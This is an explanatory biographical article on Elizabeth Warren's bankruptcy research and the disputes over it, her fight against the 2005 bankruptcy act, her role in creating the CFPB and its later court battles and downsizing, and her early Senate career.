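# Elizabeth Warren: from bankruptcy scholar to senator scrutinizing AI

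## Law teaching and bankruptcy research, 1977 to 2009

Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, is the senior United States senator from Massachusetts and has been in office since January 2013. Since January 2025 she has been the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the Senate Banking Committee. She ran for president in 2020, and since 2024 she has devoted a growing share of her committee work to the companies that build artificial intelligence and the chips it runs on. Before entering politics, she taught law for more than thirty years. She made her name in bankruptcy law by collecting data from court files, which few law professors did at the time.

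Warren, born in Oklahoma City in 1949, earned a degree in speech pathology from the University of Houston in 1970 and a law degree from Rutgers in 1976. She lectured at Rutgers for a year from 1977, then moved to the University of Houston's law school, where she won tenure in 1981. The University of Texas made her a full professor in 1983, and the University of Pennsylvania hired her in 1987. She spent a year at Harvard as a visiting professor in 1992 and took a permanent chair there in 1995. In 2011 she was still the only tenured professor at Harvard Law School who had studied law at an American public university.

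Warren's first articles were in law and economics, a movement that judges legal rules by their efficiency and expects people to respond to them much as they respond to prices. In a 1980 article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, she argued that the government over-regulated public utilities and should let their rates rise automatically. A colleague from her early years at Texas remembered her as "sometimes surprisingly anti-consumer in her attitude". She brought the same outlook to bankruptcy, and later said she had expected to find that most people who filed were gaming the system or had borrowed irresponsibly.

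### Discharge, Chapter 7 and Chapter 13

People file for bankruptcy to get a discharge, a court order that cancels their remaining eligible debts. It does not cancel alimony or child support. American law offers individuals two main routes. Under Chapter 7, the debtor gives up any property worth more than an exempt amount, and a trustee sells it to pay creditors. The debtor keeps future wages and gets the discharge quickly. Under Chapter 13, the debtor keeps the property and repays part of the debt out of income, over three to five years today and typically three in the early 1980s.

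In *Economic versus Sociological Approaches to Legal Research* (1991), the economist Michelle White expressed the choice to file for bankruptcy in symbols. L(1 + r) is the debt with interest, A is the debtor's assets, E is the exempt amount, and F is the cost of filing, which in 1981 was about $560 in court and lawyer's fees. Someone whose assets fall below the exemption gains from Chapter 7 when L(1 + r) is greater than F. Someone with more property gains when L(1 + r) is greater than (A − E) + F. So a person who owes $10,000 and owns $4,000 of goods in a state that exempts $3,000 gives up $1,560, made up of $1,000 in goods and $560 in fees, to discharge the debt.

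In White's model, a calculating debtor in Chapter 13 will never offer creditors more than A − E, however large her salary, because she can always switch to Chapter 7 and lose only that amount.

Congress had assumed that debtors would respond to financial incentives. In 1978 it attached a wider discharge to Chapter 13 to encourage people to use it, and in 1984 it reduced what they could keep under Chapter 7. In *The Use of Empirical Data in Formulating Bankruptcy Policy* (1987), Sullivan, Warren and Westbrook objected that nobody had checked whether many debtors respond to such incentives. They also raised a moral objection to the wider discharge, citing a man who used it to escape a court award to a woman he had attacked with a claw hammer. They argued that such results were not justified if the incentive influenced only a handful of people.

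### *As We Forgive Our Debtors* and the dispute over it

Warren worked with Teresa Sullivan, a sociologist at Texas, and Jay Westbrook, a fellow law professor. They saw that bankruptcy suits research better than most kinds of lawsuit because every filer must give the court detailed schedules of income, property and debts. They collected about 1,500 personal cases filed in 1981 in Illinois, Pennsylvania and Texas, and published the results in 1989 as *As We Forgive Our Debtors*.

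The average household in the sample had an income of $15,800, assets of $29,400 and debts of $38,600. The average American household that year earned $25,800. Three quarters of the bankrupt households were still above the poverty line. The debtors worked in much the same mix of occupations as everyone else but earned less than was usual in those jobs. The authors saw them as ordinary workers who had been through a layoff, an illness or some other misfortune. Warren later said the research persuaded her that abuse was rare, and she called the experience "worse than disillusionment".

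White read the same figures and was unconvinced. Filers would also have low pay for their occupations if some had gambled on starting a business and lost, because those who won never appear in bankruptcy court. About 10 percent of the sample were failed entrepreneurs, 8 percent had filed before, and 10 percent were credit card abusers by the book's criteria. White took all three as signs of some advance planning. Only 1 to 2 percent had large uninsured medical debts, the clearest sign in the files of an unavoidable bankruptcy.

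White also objected to the book's statistics. Warren and her coauthors had tried to predict who chose Chapter 13, first from economic facts such as assets and debts, then from social ones such as marital status and occupation. The economic facts explained 12 percent of the variation and the social facts 36 percent, and they declared that the simple economic model "can be laid to rest". White answered that no economist would compare the two sets of facts that way. She said the proper test is whether economic facts still matter once the social ones are in the equation, and in the book's own combined regression all of the economic facts still mattered.

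White was right about the regression. Her count of people who planned for bankruptcy is less reliable, because a shop's failure doesn't show that its owner opened it with bankruptcy in mind. She conceded that planned and unplanned bankruptcies are both common, and that the files rarely contain enough information to tell them apart.

A harsher attack came from Philip Shuchman, a Rutgers law professor who had done earlier empirical work on bankruptcy. Sullivan, Warren and Westbrook had quoted him approvingly in 1987. In a long 1990 review in the *Rutgers Law Review*, he accused them of scientific misconduct, and a similar complaint reached the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had helped fund the research. The public copy of the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout of M90050022* (2021), a memo from the early 1990s, has the names blacked out, but the details match this dispute.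 The complainant said that the authors had failed to credit earlier work, ignored contrary findings and used misleading statistics. He called three of their claims false: that theirs was the largest study of its kind, that they had discovered how misleading the official court statistics were, and that they had chosen those three states for the reasons they gave. He also said they would not let him check their raw data against the court files.

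The NSF Office of Inspector General found no misconduct, but it did not check whether the authors' numbers were right. Its investigator considered the complaints about the book a scholarly dispute of the sort that book reviews exist to settle. The raw data troubled him more. One author's letters had given the impression that the team held the case identifiers and was withholding them under federal privacy rules, an excuse he thought would have been bogus because those rules did not apply to the project. She then explained that the identifiers had never been in the database, because a university review board had misread the rules and required the team to leave them out. The authors offered a machine-readable copy of the data and a full list of the cases sampled, and the investigator accepted that as sufficient openness. He still regretted the board's mistake, "rendering verification of their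 data exceedingly difficult".

### Who should bear the losses: the exchange with Douglas Baird

While the Texas project was under way, Warren also challenged the leading theory of business bankruptcy, which Douglas Baird of the University of Chicago had developed with Thomas Jackson. When a firm cannot pay everyone, each creditor has reason to grab what it can before the others do, and the scramble may destroy a business worth more whole than in pieces. Baird argued that bankruptcy law exists to stop this scramble, and that its rules should be judged only by whether they increase what the creditors as a group recover. He would leave the ranking of creditors to the ordinary law that applies outside bankruptcy.

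In *Bankruptcy Policy* (1987), Warren replied that state collection law addresses a different problem. It deals with one creditor and one unpaid debt, and it never cancels a claim, so a creditor who arrives late can try again when the debtor recovers. Bankruptcy deals with a default on all debts and cancels whatever remains unpaid. "Bankruptcy is not the cause of the cost", she wrote; it only distributes losses that would occur whatever the law did. She argued that applying the state ranking of creditors in a system that cancels debts therefore means choosing who loses, and she accused Baird of making that choice while claiming to be neutral.

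She then listed considerations that Congress had already written into the Bankruptcy Code. Workers get some priority for unpaid wages because few of them can spread their risk across several employers. Creditors must often return payments they extracted shortly before the filing, so that nobody profits from pushing a weak firm into bankruptcy. Owners come last because they stood to gain most if the business did well. A firm may also get time to reorganise, which helps suppliers, customers and towns that have no legal claim on it. She admitted that such a list does not resolve any particular case and said the questions were hard because the problem itself was hard.

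Baird's reply, *Loss distribution, forum shopping, and bankruptcy* (1987, reprinted 1996), began with how much he and Warren agreed on. Both thought that most existing bankruptcy law was sound and that the law gave too little protection to workers and others hurt when a firm fails. But Baird placed this lack of protection "on a different front", because a plant closure hurts a town just as much when the firm never enters bankruptcy. He argued that a group that deserves more protection should have it both in and out of bankruptcy, because a rule that applies only in bankruptcy gives people a reason to file to benefit from it, or to avoid filing to escape it.

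Warren and Baird's central disagreement was over whether total collapse is a different kind of event from a single missed payment. Warren had the stronger case that a law that cancels debts must also distribute losses. Baird's worry that parties would file for bankruptcy to gain an advantage is also sound, and listing the values at stake does not remove it. His view became the standard starting point for theorists of corporate reorganisation. However, the recent essay *Bankruptcy Minimalism*, in the *American Bankruptcy Law Journal*, identifies a difficulty with that view, which is that when there is too little money to pay everyone, a court has to value competing rights against one another before it can respect any of them.

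### A change of party and a popular book

Warren's politics changed more slowly than her research. She was a registered Republican from 1991 to 1996, after *As We Forgive Our Debtors* had appeared, and has said she thought Republicans were the people "who best supported markets". She began to vote Democratic in 1995, the year she started to advise a federal commission on bankruptcy law. She says the party had abandoned principled support for markets and was giving large financial institutions an unfair advantage. By her own account, Gerald Ford in 1976 was the only Republican she backed in the six presidential elections before 1996. Her change of party therefore looks less abrupt than the registration dates suggest, though former colleagues who heard her speak in later years were startled by the change. A writer in Common Dreams (2020), a progressive outlet, disputed the idea that she came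 late to the left and traced her concern with inequality to her work on how companies fail.

In 2003, while fighting the bill that became the 2005 bankruptcy act, Warren published *The Two-Income Trap*, her first book for a general audience, with her daughter, Amelia Warren Tyagi. They argued that middle-class families were going broke on fixed costs, especially the price of a house near good schools, and that spending on restaurants and clothes had little to do with it. In the past, a mother at home could go out to work if the father lost his job or fell ill. Once both parents' pay was committed to the mortgage, the family no longer had that reserve, and losing either income could ruin it financially.

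The book centres on a comparison of two typical families, in inflation-adjusted dollars. It gives taxes as a share of income, 24 percent for the earlier family and 33 percent for the later one, and the table converts them to dollars.

| | Early 1970s, one earner | Early 2000s, two earners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $38,700 | $67,800 | +$29,100 |
| Taxes | $9,288 | $22,374 | +$13,086 |
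| Child care | none | $9,670 | +$9,670 |
| Mortgage | $5,310 | $9,000 | +$3,690 |
| Cars | $5,140 | $8,000 | +$2,860 |
| Health insurance | $1,030 | $1,650 | +$620 |
| Left for everything else | about $17,900 | about $17,100 | about −$800 |

The second family earns 75 percent more than the first but has slightly less left for food, clothes and savings. It has committed about three quarters of its income in advance, compared with a little over half for the first family.

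Todd Zywicki, a law professor at George Mason University, converted the taxes to dollars in a 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article. He pointed out that Warren and Tyagi had given every other cost in dollars, which made the largest increase on the list look small. Taxes rose by 140 percent and mortgage payments by 69 percent. As a share of income, mortgage payments fell slightly, from 13.7 to 13.3 percent, and spending on cars and health insurance also fell.

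Zywicki's arithmetic is correct, and it weakens the book's claim that a bidding war for houses caused most of families' financial strain. It does less to weaken the argument that two-income families are trapped. Taxes and child care account for most of the increase in costs, and both grow when a second parent takes a job, so by his figures a second salary still adds very little spare money.

Other critics challenged Warren and Tyagi's assumptions. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, argued in 2019 that they had used the wrong inflation measure for individual categories of spending and had overlooked the growing size of houses. An earlier critic in Boston Review granted that costs had risen but said that families were getting more for their money, including better medicine. Another reply in Boston Review accepted that families face real risks but called bankruptcy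 a "blunt instrument" for covering them and argued that health insurance is the better answer to the cost of illness.

### How many bankruptcies are medical?

Warren's most widely quoted research was about illness. The court files from 1981 had shown few large medical debts, but court files are a poor source of information about illness because they list who is owed money. A hospital bill paid by credit card appears as a card debt, and wages lost to a bad back do not appear at all. The later studies asked the debtors themselves about illness.

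For *Illness and Injury as Contributors to Bankruptcy* (2005), David Himmelstein, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,771 people who had filed for bankruptcy in five federal court districts in 2001 and interviewed 931 of them at length. They counted a bankruptcy as having a major medical cause if the debtor named illness or injury as a reason for filing, had more than $1,000 in uncovered medical bills, had lost at least two weeks' income through illness, or had mortgaged a home to pay for care. That definition covered 46.2 percent of the bankruptcies. A broader one, which added births, deaths in the family, addiction and uncontrolled gambling, covered 54.5 percent. About three quarters of the people whom illness had pushed into bankruptcy had been insured when they fell ill.

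The same group's national study, published in 2009, drew on 2,314 people who filed in 2007. The researchers raised the threshold for medical bills from $1,000, which critics had called trivial, to $5,000 or 10 percent of family income. They classified 62.1 percent of the bankruptcies as medical. People soon cited the figure regularly in the debate over health reform, usually to claim that medical bills *cause* most American bankruptcies.

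Carlos Dobkin, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, in *Myth and Measurement* (2018), thought that version was badly wrong. Many people owe money to a hospital and never go bankrupt, and some who do go bankrupt would have done so without the hospital's bill. A survey of bankrupt people alone therefore can't show how many bankruptcies hospital bills cause. The economists instead followed the credit records of more than half a million Californians aged 25 to 64 before and after a hospital admission between 2003 and 2007. They excluded admissions for childbirth and people who had been admitted in the previous three years. Bankruptcy filings rose only slightly after admission, and the economists concluded that hospital stays cause about 4 percent of bankruptcies among adults under 65.

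Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler, his co-author on the surveys, replied that hospital stays are a narrow measure of illness. The California sample excluded people with repeated recent admissions, who are often the sickest, and it could not identify people who were ruined by outpatient treatment, prescriptions or a disabling condition but never stayed in hospital. In a 2019 survey of 910 filers, written with other colleagues but without Warren, they reported that 66.5 percent blamed their bankruptcy at least partly on medical bills or work lost to illness.

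The 4 and 62 percent figures are compatible because they count different things. If a machinist who owes $30,000 on credit cards loses his job when the plant closes, then runs up a $6,000 hospital bill and files for bankruptcy, the 2009 survey counts his bankruptcy as medical because the bill passes its threshold. Dobkin and colleagues' method counts him only if he would have avoided bankruptcy without the hospital stay, which is doubtful. If a woman goes bankrupt because multiple sclerosis has left her unable to work, illness plainly ruined her. The survey includes her, but the hospital study leaves her out if she has never spent a night in hospital.

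The surveys measure how often illness plays a part in bankruptcy, so their 62 percent figure cannot support the claim that medical bills cause most bankruptcies. The hospital study measures how many bankruptcies would not have happened without one kind of medical event, so its 4 percent figure is too narrow to represent the whole effect of ill health. The share of bankruptcies that would not have happened if nobody had fallen ill probably lies between the two figures, but neither study measured it.

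## From the bankruptcy bill to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 1995 to 2011

The argument over why people go bankrupt moved from the law reviews to Congress in the mid-1990s, as personal filings approached a million a year. In 1994 Congress created the nine-member National Bankruptcy Review Commission to propose changes to the law. Its first chairman, the former Oklahoma congressman Mike Synar, recruited Warren as senior adviser in 1995.

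The commission reported in October 1997 and split five to four on consumer bankruptcy. The majority wanted to keep Chapter 7 open without an income test, set national limits on how much home equity a debtor could keep, and stop lenders from persuading debtors to sign away the discharge of their credit card debts. Edith Jones, a federal judge and one of the dissenters, wanted a means test that would steer people who could afford to repay into Chapter 13. A bill proposing such a test had reached the House a month before the commission finished.

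Warren spent the next eight years fighting successive versions of that bill. In 1998 she explained it to Hillary Clinton, then first lady, who turned against it, and President Clinton let it die without his signature in December 2000. Hillary Clinton voted for a similar bill as a senator the following year. George W. Bush signed the final version in April 2005.

### The means test

The 2005 act applies its test to Chapter 7 filers whose debts are mainly consumer debts. The calculation runs as follows:

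1. Take the debtor's average monthly income over the six calendar months before filing, leave out Social Security, and multiply by 12. If the result is no higher than the state median for a household of that size, the debtor passes.
2. If it is higher, subtract living costs from the monthly income. Standards that the tax authorities use when collecting back taxes set most of the allowances for food, clothing, housing and transport. Taxes, child care and some other costs count at their actual amount.
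3. Subtract monthly payments on mortgages and car loans, and on debts with legal priority, such as child support.
4. Multiply what remains by 60, for five years of payments. Under the original thresholds, which rise with inflation, a debtor with less than $6,000 passed and one with $10,000 or more failed. A debtor in between failed if the money would cover at least a quarter of her ordinary unsecured debts.

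A debtor who fails the means test can still use Chapter 7 by proving special circumstances, such as a serious illness. Otherwise the court dismisses the case or, if the debtor agrees, moves it to Chapter 13.

Suppose a debtor above the median has $150 a month left, or $9,000 over five years. She fails the test if she owes $30,000 on credit cards, because $9,000 is more than a quarter of her debt ($7,500), but passes if she owes $50,000, because it is less than a quarter ($12,500). The six-month average can also mislead, because it still includes the salary of somebody who lost a well-paid job last month.

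Supporters of the act pointed out that filings kept rising through the 1990s boom despite low unemployment. Jones and Todd Zywicki argued in *It's Time for Means-Testing* (1999) that financial distress could not explain the rise and that bankruptcy had lost much of its stigma. Lenders added that other customers paid for bankruptcy losses through higher interest rates. A study financed by card companies estimated that a quarter of Chapter 7 filers could repay at least 30 percent of their non-mortgage debts. Marianne Culhane and Michaela White of Creighton University applied a proposed means test to real Chapter 7 cases in 1999 and found that only 3.6 percent of the debtors could pay.

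In February 2005, Warren told the Senate Judiciary Committee that card companies often collected large sums in interest and fees before a customer filed for bankruptcy. Senator Joe Biden of Delaware, where several large card issuers had their headquarters, called her argument "mildly demagogic". He said her real complaint was about interest rates, which the bill did not cover. Warren answered that if Congress would not fix that problem, it should not take away families' "last shred of protection". Biden conceded that she was "very good", and voted for the bill a month later. He was right that interest rates were a separate question, but Warren's reply was sound, since the bill took away a remedy for expensive credit without replacing it.

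Filings fell steeply after the act took effect. In *Did Bankruptcy Reform Fail?* (2008), Warren and five colleagues compared people who filed in 2001 with people who filed in 2007 and found similar incomes. If the act had screened out people able to pay, the typical filer's income should have fallen. They concluded that the act had kept out struggling families along with everyone else, largely by making bankruptcy more expensive and complicated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the average lawyer's fee for a Chapter 7 case rose from $712 to $1,078.

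The lenders' promise that the act would make credit cheaper held up better. In *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (2021), Tal Gross and colleagues found that card interest rates fell by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for each one-point drop in the risk that a borrower would file. But they also found that the act made uninsured people who were hospitalized 70 percent less likely to get bankruptcy relief.

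### A safety regulator for loans

Losing the bankruptcy fight led Warren to focus on the loans themselves. In "Unsafe at Any Rate", a 2007 article in the journal *Democracy*, she wrote that a family could refinance its home with a mortgage that carried a one-in-five chance of losing it, though nobody could buy a toaster with the same chance of burning the house down. She proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission to keep dangerous loans off the market, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission did with dangerous toasters.

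She blamed the gap on how the federal government divided up regulation. Several agencies supervised banks, but their main job was to keep the banks solvent, and fees that hurt customers could help do that. A bank could choose its regulator by changing its charter, which discouraged any one agency from being strict. States could do little, because federal law let a national bank charge customers in every state the interest rates its home state allowed. Many mortgage brokers and payday lenders had no federal supervisor. Warren wanted one agency to regulate financial products, whoever sold them.

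"Making Credit Safer", her 2008 article with Oren Bar-Gill, a law professor at New York University, supplied the economic argument. It starts from the mistakes borrowers make. Some don't understand the contract, and others understand it but misjudge their future behaviour, for example by assuming they will never pay late. Lenders then have reason to cut the prices that customers notice and raise the ones they overlook.

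An example shows why competition may not correct this. One card charges 10 percent interest and a $40 late fee, and a rival charges 12 percent and no late fee. A customer who expects to carry a $1,000 balance for a year and always pay on time compares $100 with $120 and picks the first card. If she then pays late twice, it costs her $180. The rival could spend money teaching people about late fees, but other firms would benefit from the lesson without paying for it and could copy the safer card. Disclosure has a related weakness, because a customer who reads an accurate statement of the fee still doesn't know how often she will pay it.

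One of economists' objections was that a loan that ruins one borrower may rescue another, whereas a faulty toaster is dangerous to anyone who plugs it in. Two 2011 studies of payday loans found different effects. Adair Morse found that Californian communities with payday lenders had fewer foreclosures after natural disasters. Brian Melzer found that access to payday loans made it harder for families to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills.

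Borrowers also learn. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied a bank that let customers choose between a card with an annual fee and one with a higher interest rate. About 40 percent chose the card that cost them more, but most of the mistakes were small, and customers who made large ones were more likely to switch. David Evans and Joshua Wright predicted in 2009 that the Obama administration's version of Warren's agency would raise interest rates by at least 1.6 percentage points and reduce lending.

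The best test of the theory came from the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which Congress passed before the agency existed. The law restricted late fees, over-limit fees and sudden rate increases. If competition had already pushed total prices down to cost, lenders should have recovered the lost fees by charging more interest. Agarwal and another group of colleagues (2015) found no sign that they did, or that they lent less, and estimated that the law saved customers $11.9 billion a year. This supports Bar-Gill and Warren on credit card fees, but it does not settle whether a regulator should ban a risky loan that some people use well.

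### The Congressional Oversight Panel

In October 2008 Congress authorised the Treasury to spend $700 billion on rescuing the financial system and created the five-member Congressional Oversight Panel to monitor the rescue. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, appointed Warren, and the members chose her as chair. The panel could hold hearings, request documents from federal agencies and publish monthly reports. It could not subpoena witnesses, stop payments or change the terms of a rescue, so its influence depended on publicity.

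Warren used that influence in the panel's February 2009 report. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary until January, had said the government bought bank shares "at or near par", meaning that $100 of public money bought shares worth about $100. The panel hired the valuation firm Duff & Phelps to check the ten largest purchases.

The shares paid a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. Private investors were demanding more; Warren Buffett, for example, had obtained 10 percent from Goldman Sachs in September 2008. An investor who requires 10 percent will pay only $50 for a share that yields $5 a year forever. Treasury's shares were worth more than that because the dividend would rise and the banks also gave Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price. The valuers estimated what a private buyer would have paid for the shares and warrants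 together on the day of each deal.

| Purchases in 2008 | Treasury paid | Estimated value | Value per $100 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight under the main bank programme | $124 billion | $97 billion | $78 |
| AIG, and a second purchase from Citigroup | $60 billion | $25 billion | $41 |
| All other banks, by extrapolation | $70 billion | $54 billion | about $78 |
| Total | $254 billion | $176 billion | $69 |

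Treasury had therefore paid about $78 billion more than the assets were worth. The panel accepted that Treasury could have had good reasons to overpay, such as offering every bank the same terms so that none looked weak. But it objected that Paulson had described a subsidy as a purchase at a fair price.

The bank programmes later returned about $275 billion on $245 billion invested. That profit does not refute the panel's estimate, although defenders of the rescue cite it against critics. Private investors would have charged far more than Treasury did to take the same risk in 2008, and the banks' later recovery, which government support helped bring about, does not change what investors would have charged then.

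The panel also gave Warren a way to promote her older idea. Congress had required the panel to recommend reforms of financial regulation, and its January 2009 report on the subject called for stronger federal protection for borrowers. The two Republican members dissented.

### What Congress created, and who ran it

President Obama proposed a consumer finance agency in June 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act created the CFPB in July 2010. Congress gave the bureau many of the consumer protection powers that seven agencies had shared, as GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) describes. It also gave the bureau new enforcement powers and the job of handling complaints.

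The bureau can write rules, examine firms and sue them. It examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. Smaller banks answer to their existing supervisors, and Congress exempted most car dealers. The bureau cannot cap interest rates. It can act against "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. The definition of abuse includes taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's failure to understand a product's risks or costs. That definition is close to the argument of "Making Credit Safer".

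Congress departed from Warren's 2007 plan by choosing a single director over a commission. The director would serve a five-year term, and the president could remove him or her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bureau's money would come from the Federal Reserve, without an annual vote in Congress, and would be capped at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. A council of financial regulators could overturn by a two-thirds vote any rule that threatened the banking system.

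In September 2010 Obama made Warren an assistant to the president and a special adviser to the Treasury secretary so that she could set up the bureau. Neither post required a Senate vote. Over the next ten months she hired its first senior staff, including Richard Cordray, a former Ohio attorney general, as head of enforcement. She also began a project to combine two overlapping mortgage disclosure forms into one that borrowers could understand.

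Many of her supporters expected Obama to nominate her as director. Banks opposed her, and even Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who had steered the law through the Senate, doubted that she could win confirmation. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators, enough to sustain a filibuster, said they would block any nominee until Congress replaced the director with a board, took annual control of the bureau's budget and gave bank regulators more say over its rules. Obama nominated Cordray in July, days before the bureau opened, and Warren left at the start of August.

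Republicans continued their blockade after Obama chose Cordray, filibustering the nomination in December 2011. Obama installed him during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. Warren's unpopularity with banks therefore explains only part of why she never ran the agency.

### The bureau before the Supreme Court

Critics of the bureau's design had a serious constitutional argument. One official could write rules for a large part of the economy, enforce them and collect penalties, yet the president could not freely dismiss that official and Congress could not withhold the bureau's funding in its yearly budget. Businesses in disputes with the bureau challenged both the limits on dismissal and the funding arrangement in court.

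Seila Law, a California firm that offered debt relief, refused to hand over documents and challenged the director's protection from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court sided with the firm, 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. Earlier cases had allowed exceptions for some expert commissions with several members and for some junior officials, but a lone director with such wide powers fit neither exception. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that the Constitution leaves the design of agencies largely to Congress. The Court struck down the job protection but left the rest of the bureau in place.

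Payday lenders challenged the funding, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate public money and that an open-ended claim on the Federal Reserve did not qualify. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the ruling let Congress give up its strongest means of controlling an agency.

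The two rulings preserved the bureau but gave each new president control of it. Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump's director in January 2021. Trump dismissed Biden's director in February 2025 and put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of the bureau. Vought ordered the staff to stop work.

### The bureau in late 2026

The 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act lowered the ceiling on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026), a law-firm commentary in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, calls the cut a "durable constraint" but notes that the bureau's authority under Dodd-Frank is unchanged. The administration also argued in late 2025 that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, of which there were none, but a federal judge rejected that argument.

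The courts have so far prevented mass layoffs. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, then proposed in March 2026 to cut about two-thirds. In June, an appeals court stopped it from carrying out the revised plan immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July, a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its staff union that postpones the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

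Many employees have left anyway. A second audit, GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* of December 2026, found that 679 people, almost 40 percent of the staff, retired or resigned between January 2025 and July 2026. The proposed cut of 1,152 full-time posts, or 67 percent, implies that the workforce would fall from about 1,700 to fewer than 600.

Enforcement has shrunk much more than the staff. The bureau closed 83 percent of its open examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has brought one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Its leaders told GAO they wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the legal limits on their authority. They intend to leave more supervision to states with "ample authority" but have not identified which states or firms they mean. They did not answer the auditors' questions about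 trends in supervision.

Warren led the five senior Democrats who requested GAO's reviews, according to Vixio's *Competing Reports on CFPB Downsizing Signal Continued Volatility for Regulated Firms*. As the Banking Committee's ranking member, she also issued a report, *The Price of Gutting the CFPB*, in February 2026.

The bureau still has no permanent director. Berry (2026), in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*, reported that Vought's term as acting director ended on 1 August and that Mark Paoletta, his chief legal officer at the bureau, took over. Trump's nominee is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, described the bureau as largely inoperable.

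The Banking Committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 in September. Democrats objected that he is too close to the industry he would oversee, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised his "balanced and pragmatic" approach to regulation in a letter to senators, *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026), and in early December was still urging the full Senate to confirm him. If the Senate does not vote before the session ends, Trump will probably have to resubmit the nomination in January, to a committee that Warren is due to chair.

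## Senate elections, committee seats and the 2020 presidential campaign

Warren announced her Senate candidacy on 14 September 2011, six weeks after leaving the bureau. Her opponent, Scott Brown, had won the Massachusetts seat for the Republicans in a 2010 special election after Ted Kennedy's death. He was hard to attack on financial regulation, her usual subject, because he was one of three Republican senators who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act. Brown presented himself as a moderate, but Warren argued that he voted with his party's leaders too often for that. He called her "Professor Warren" to make her sound elitist. A video of her saying that nobody "got rich on his own", because factories depend on roads, schools and police that everyone pays for, had already won her a national following.

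Business groups campaigned against Warren in 2012. Rob Engstrom, political director of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said no other candidate that year was a "greater threat to free enterprise". She raised $39 million, more than any other Senate candidate. To discourage advertising by outside groups, she and Brown had agreed that whichever of them an advertisement helped would give half its cost to charity. Even so, the race cost about $82 million, a record for the state.

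Warren won by 53.7 percent to 46.2 and became the first woman to represent Massachusetts in the Senate. Brown ran 8.6 points ahead of Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, so he might well have kept his seat in a year without a presidential election. Warren won her later races more easily, beating Geoff Diehl, a state representative, by 60 percent to 36 in 2018 and John Deaton, a lawyer known for his work on cryptocurrency cases, by 60 to 40 in 2024.

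### Committee seats and what they allow

Senate Democrats gave Warren a seat on the Banking Committee in December 2012. Bank lobbyists had tried to keep her off it, according to David Dayen (2024) of *The American Prospect*, a liberal magazine. The committee oversees the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFPB. It also handles housing and export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. In December 2016 she gained a seat on the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the annual defense bill.

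An ordinary committee member usually gets about five minutes per round to question witnesses at a hearing. She can send them written questions afterwards, propose amendments, and vote on bills and nominees. She can also write to agencies and companies, but they have no legal duty to answer.

A ranking member also directs the minority's staff, invites some of the witnesses and negotiates bills with the chair. She can publish reports but cannot schedule a hearing, put a bill to a vote or issue a subpoena on her own. The chair sets the calendar, chooses hearing topics and decides which bills and nominees come up for a vote. The chair also initiates subpoenas, usually with the ranking member's consent or a majority vote, and needs a majority to get a bill out of committee.

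### "Too big for trial"

Warren's first Banking Committee hearing, on 14 February 2013, shows how little time a new member has. The chair, Tim Johnson, had chosen the progress of the Dodd-Frank rules as the subject and called seven senior officials to testify. Only he and the ranking member made opening statements. Warren used her few minutes to ask the regulators when they had last taken a big Wall Street bank to trial.

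She first explained that a regulator who will never go to trial has little leverage in settlement talks, according to the transcript in *When Did You Bring Them to Trial?* (2013). A bank that earns billions by breaking the law can pay the settlement out of those profits. If it makes $3 billion from an illegal practice and settles for $1 billion, for example, it is still $2 billion ahead. A settlement also spares the bank days of public testimony about what it did.

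Thomas Curry ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. He said he did not have to bring banks to trial, because he could correct their conduct through agreed orders. Warren replied that she had asked when he *did* bring them to trial. Elisse Walter, who chaired the SEC, said the law limited the penalties her agency could win in court, so it weighed those against what a bank would pay to settle. Walter promised to look up the agency's last trial. None of the other officials offered an example, and Warren said she was worried that "too big to fail" had become "too big for trial".

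She then asked Curry in writing whether the OCC had studied what the public loses when a bank settles without admitting guilt. The OCC had no such research, according to *Senator Warren Pushes Federal Authorities on Bank Prosecutions* (2013), a summary by the law firm Orrick. In May she asked the Federal Reserve, the Justice Department and the SEC the same question. Her complaint, that nobody had checked whether the policy worked, resembled the one she and her coauthors had made about bankruptcy incentives in 1987.

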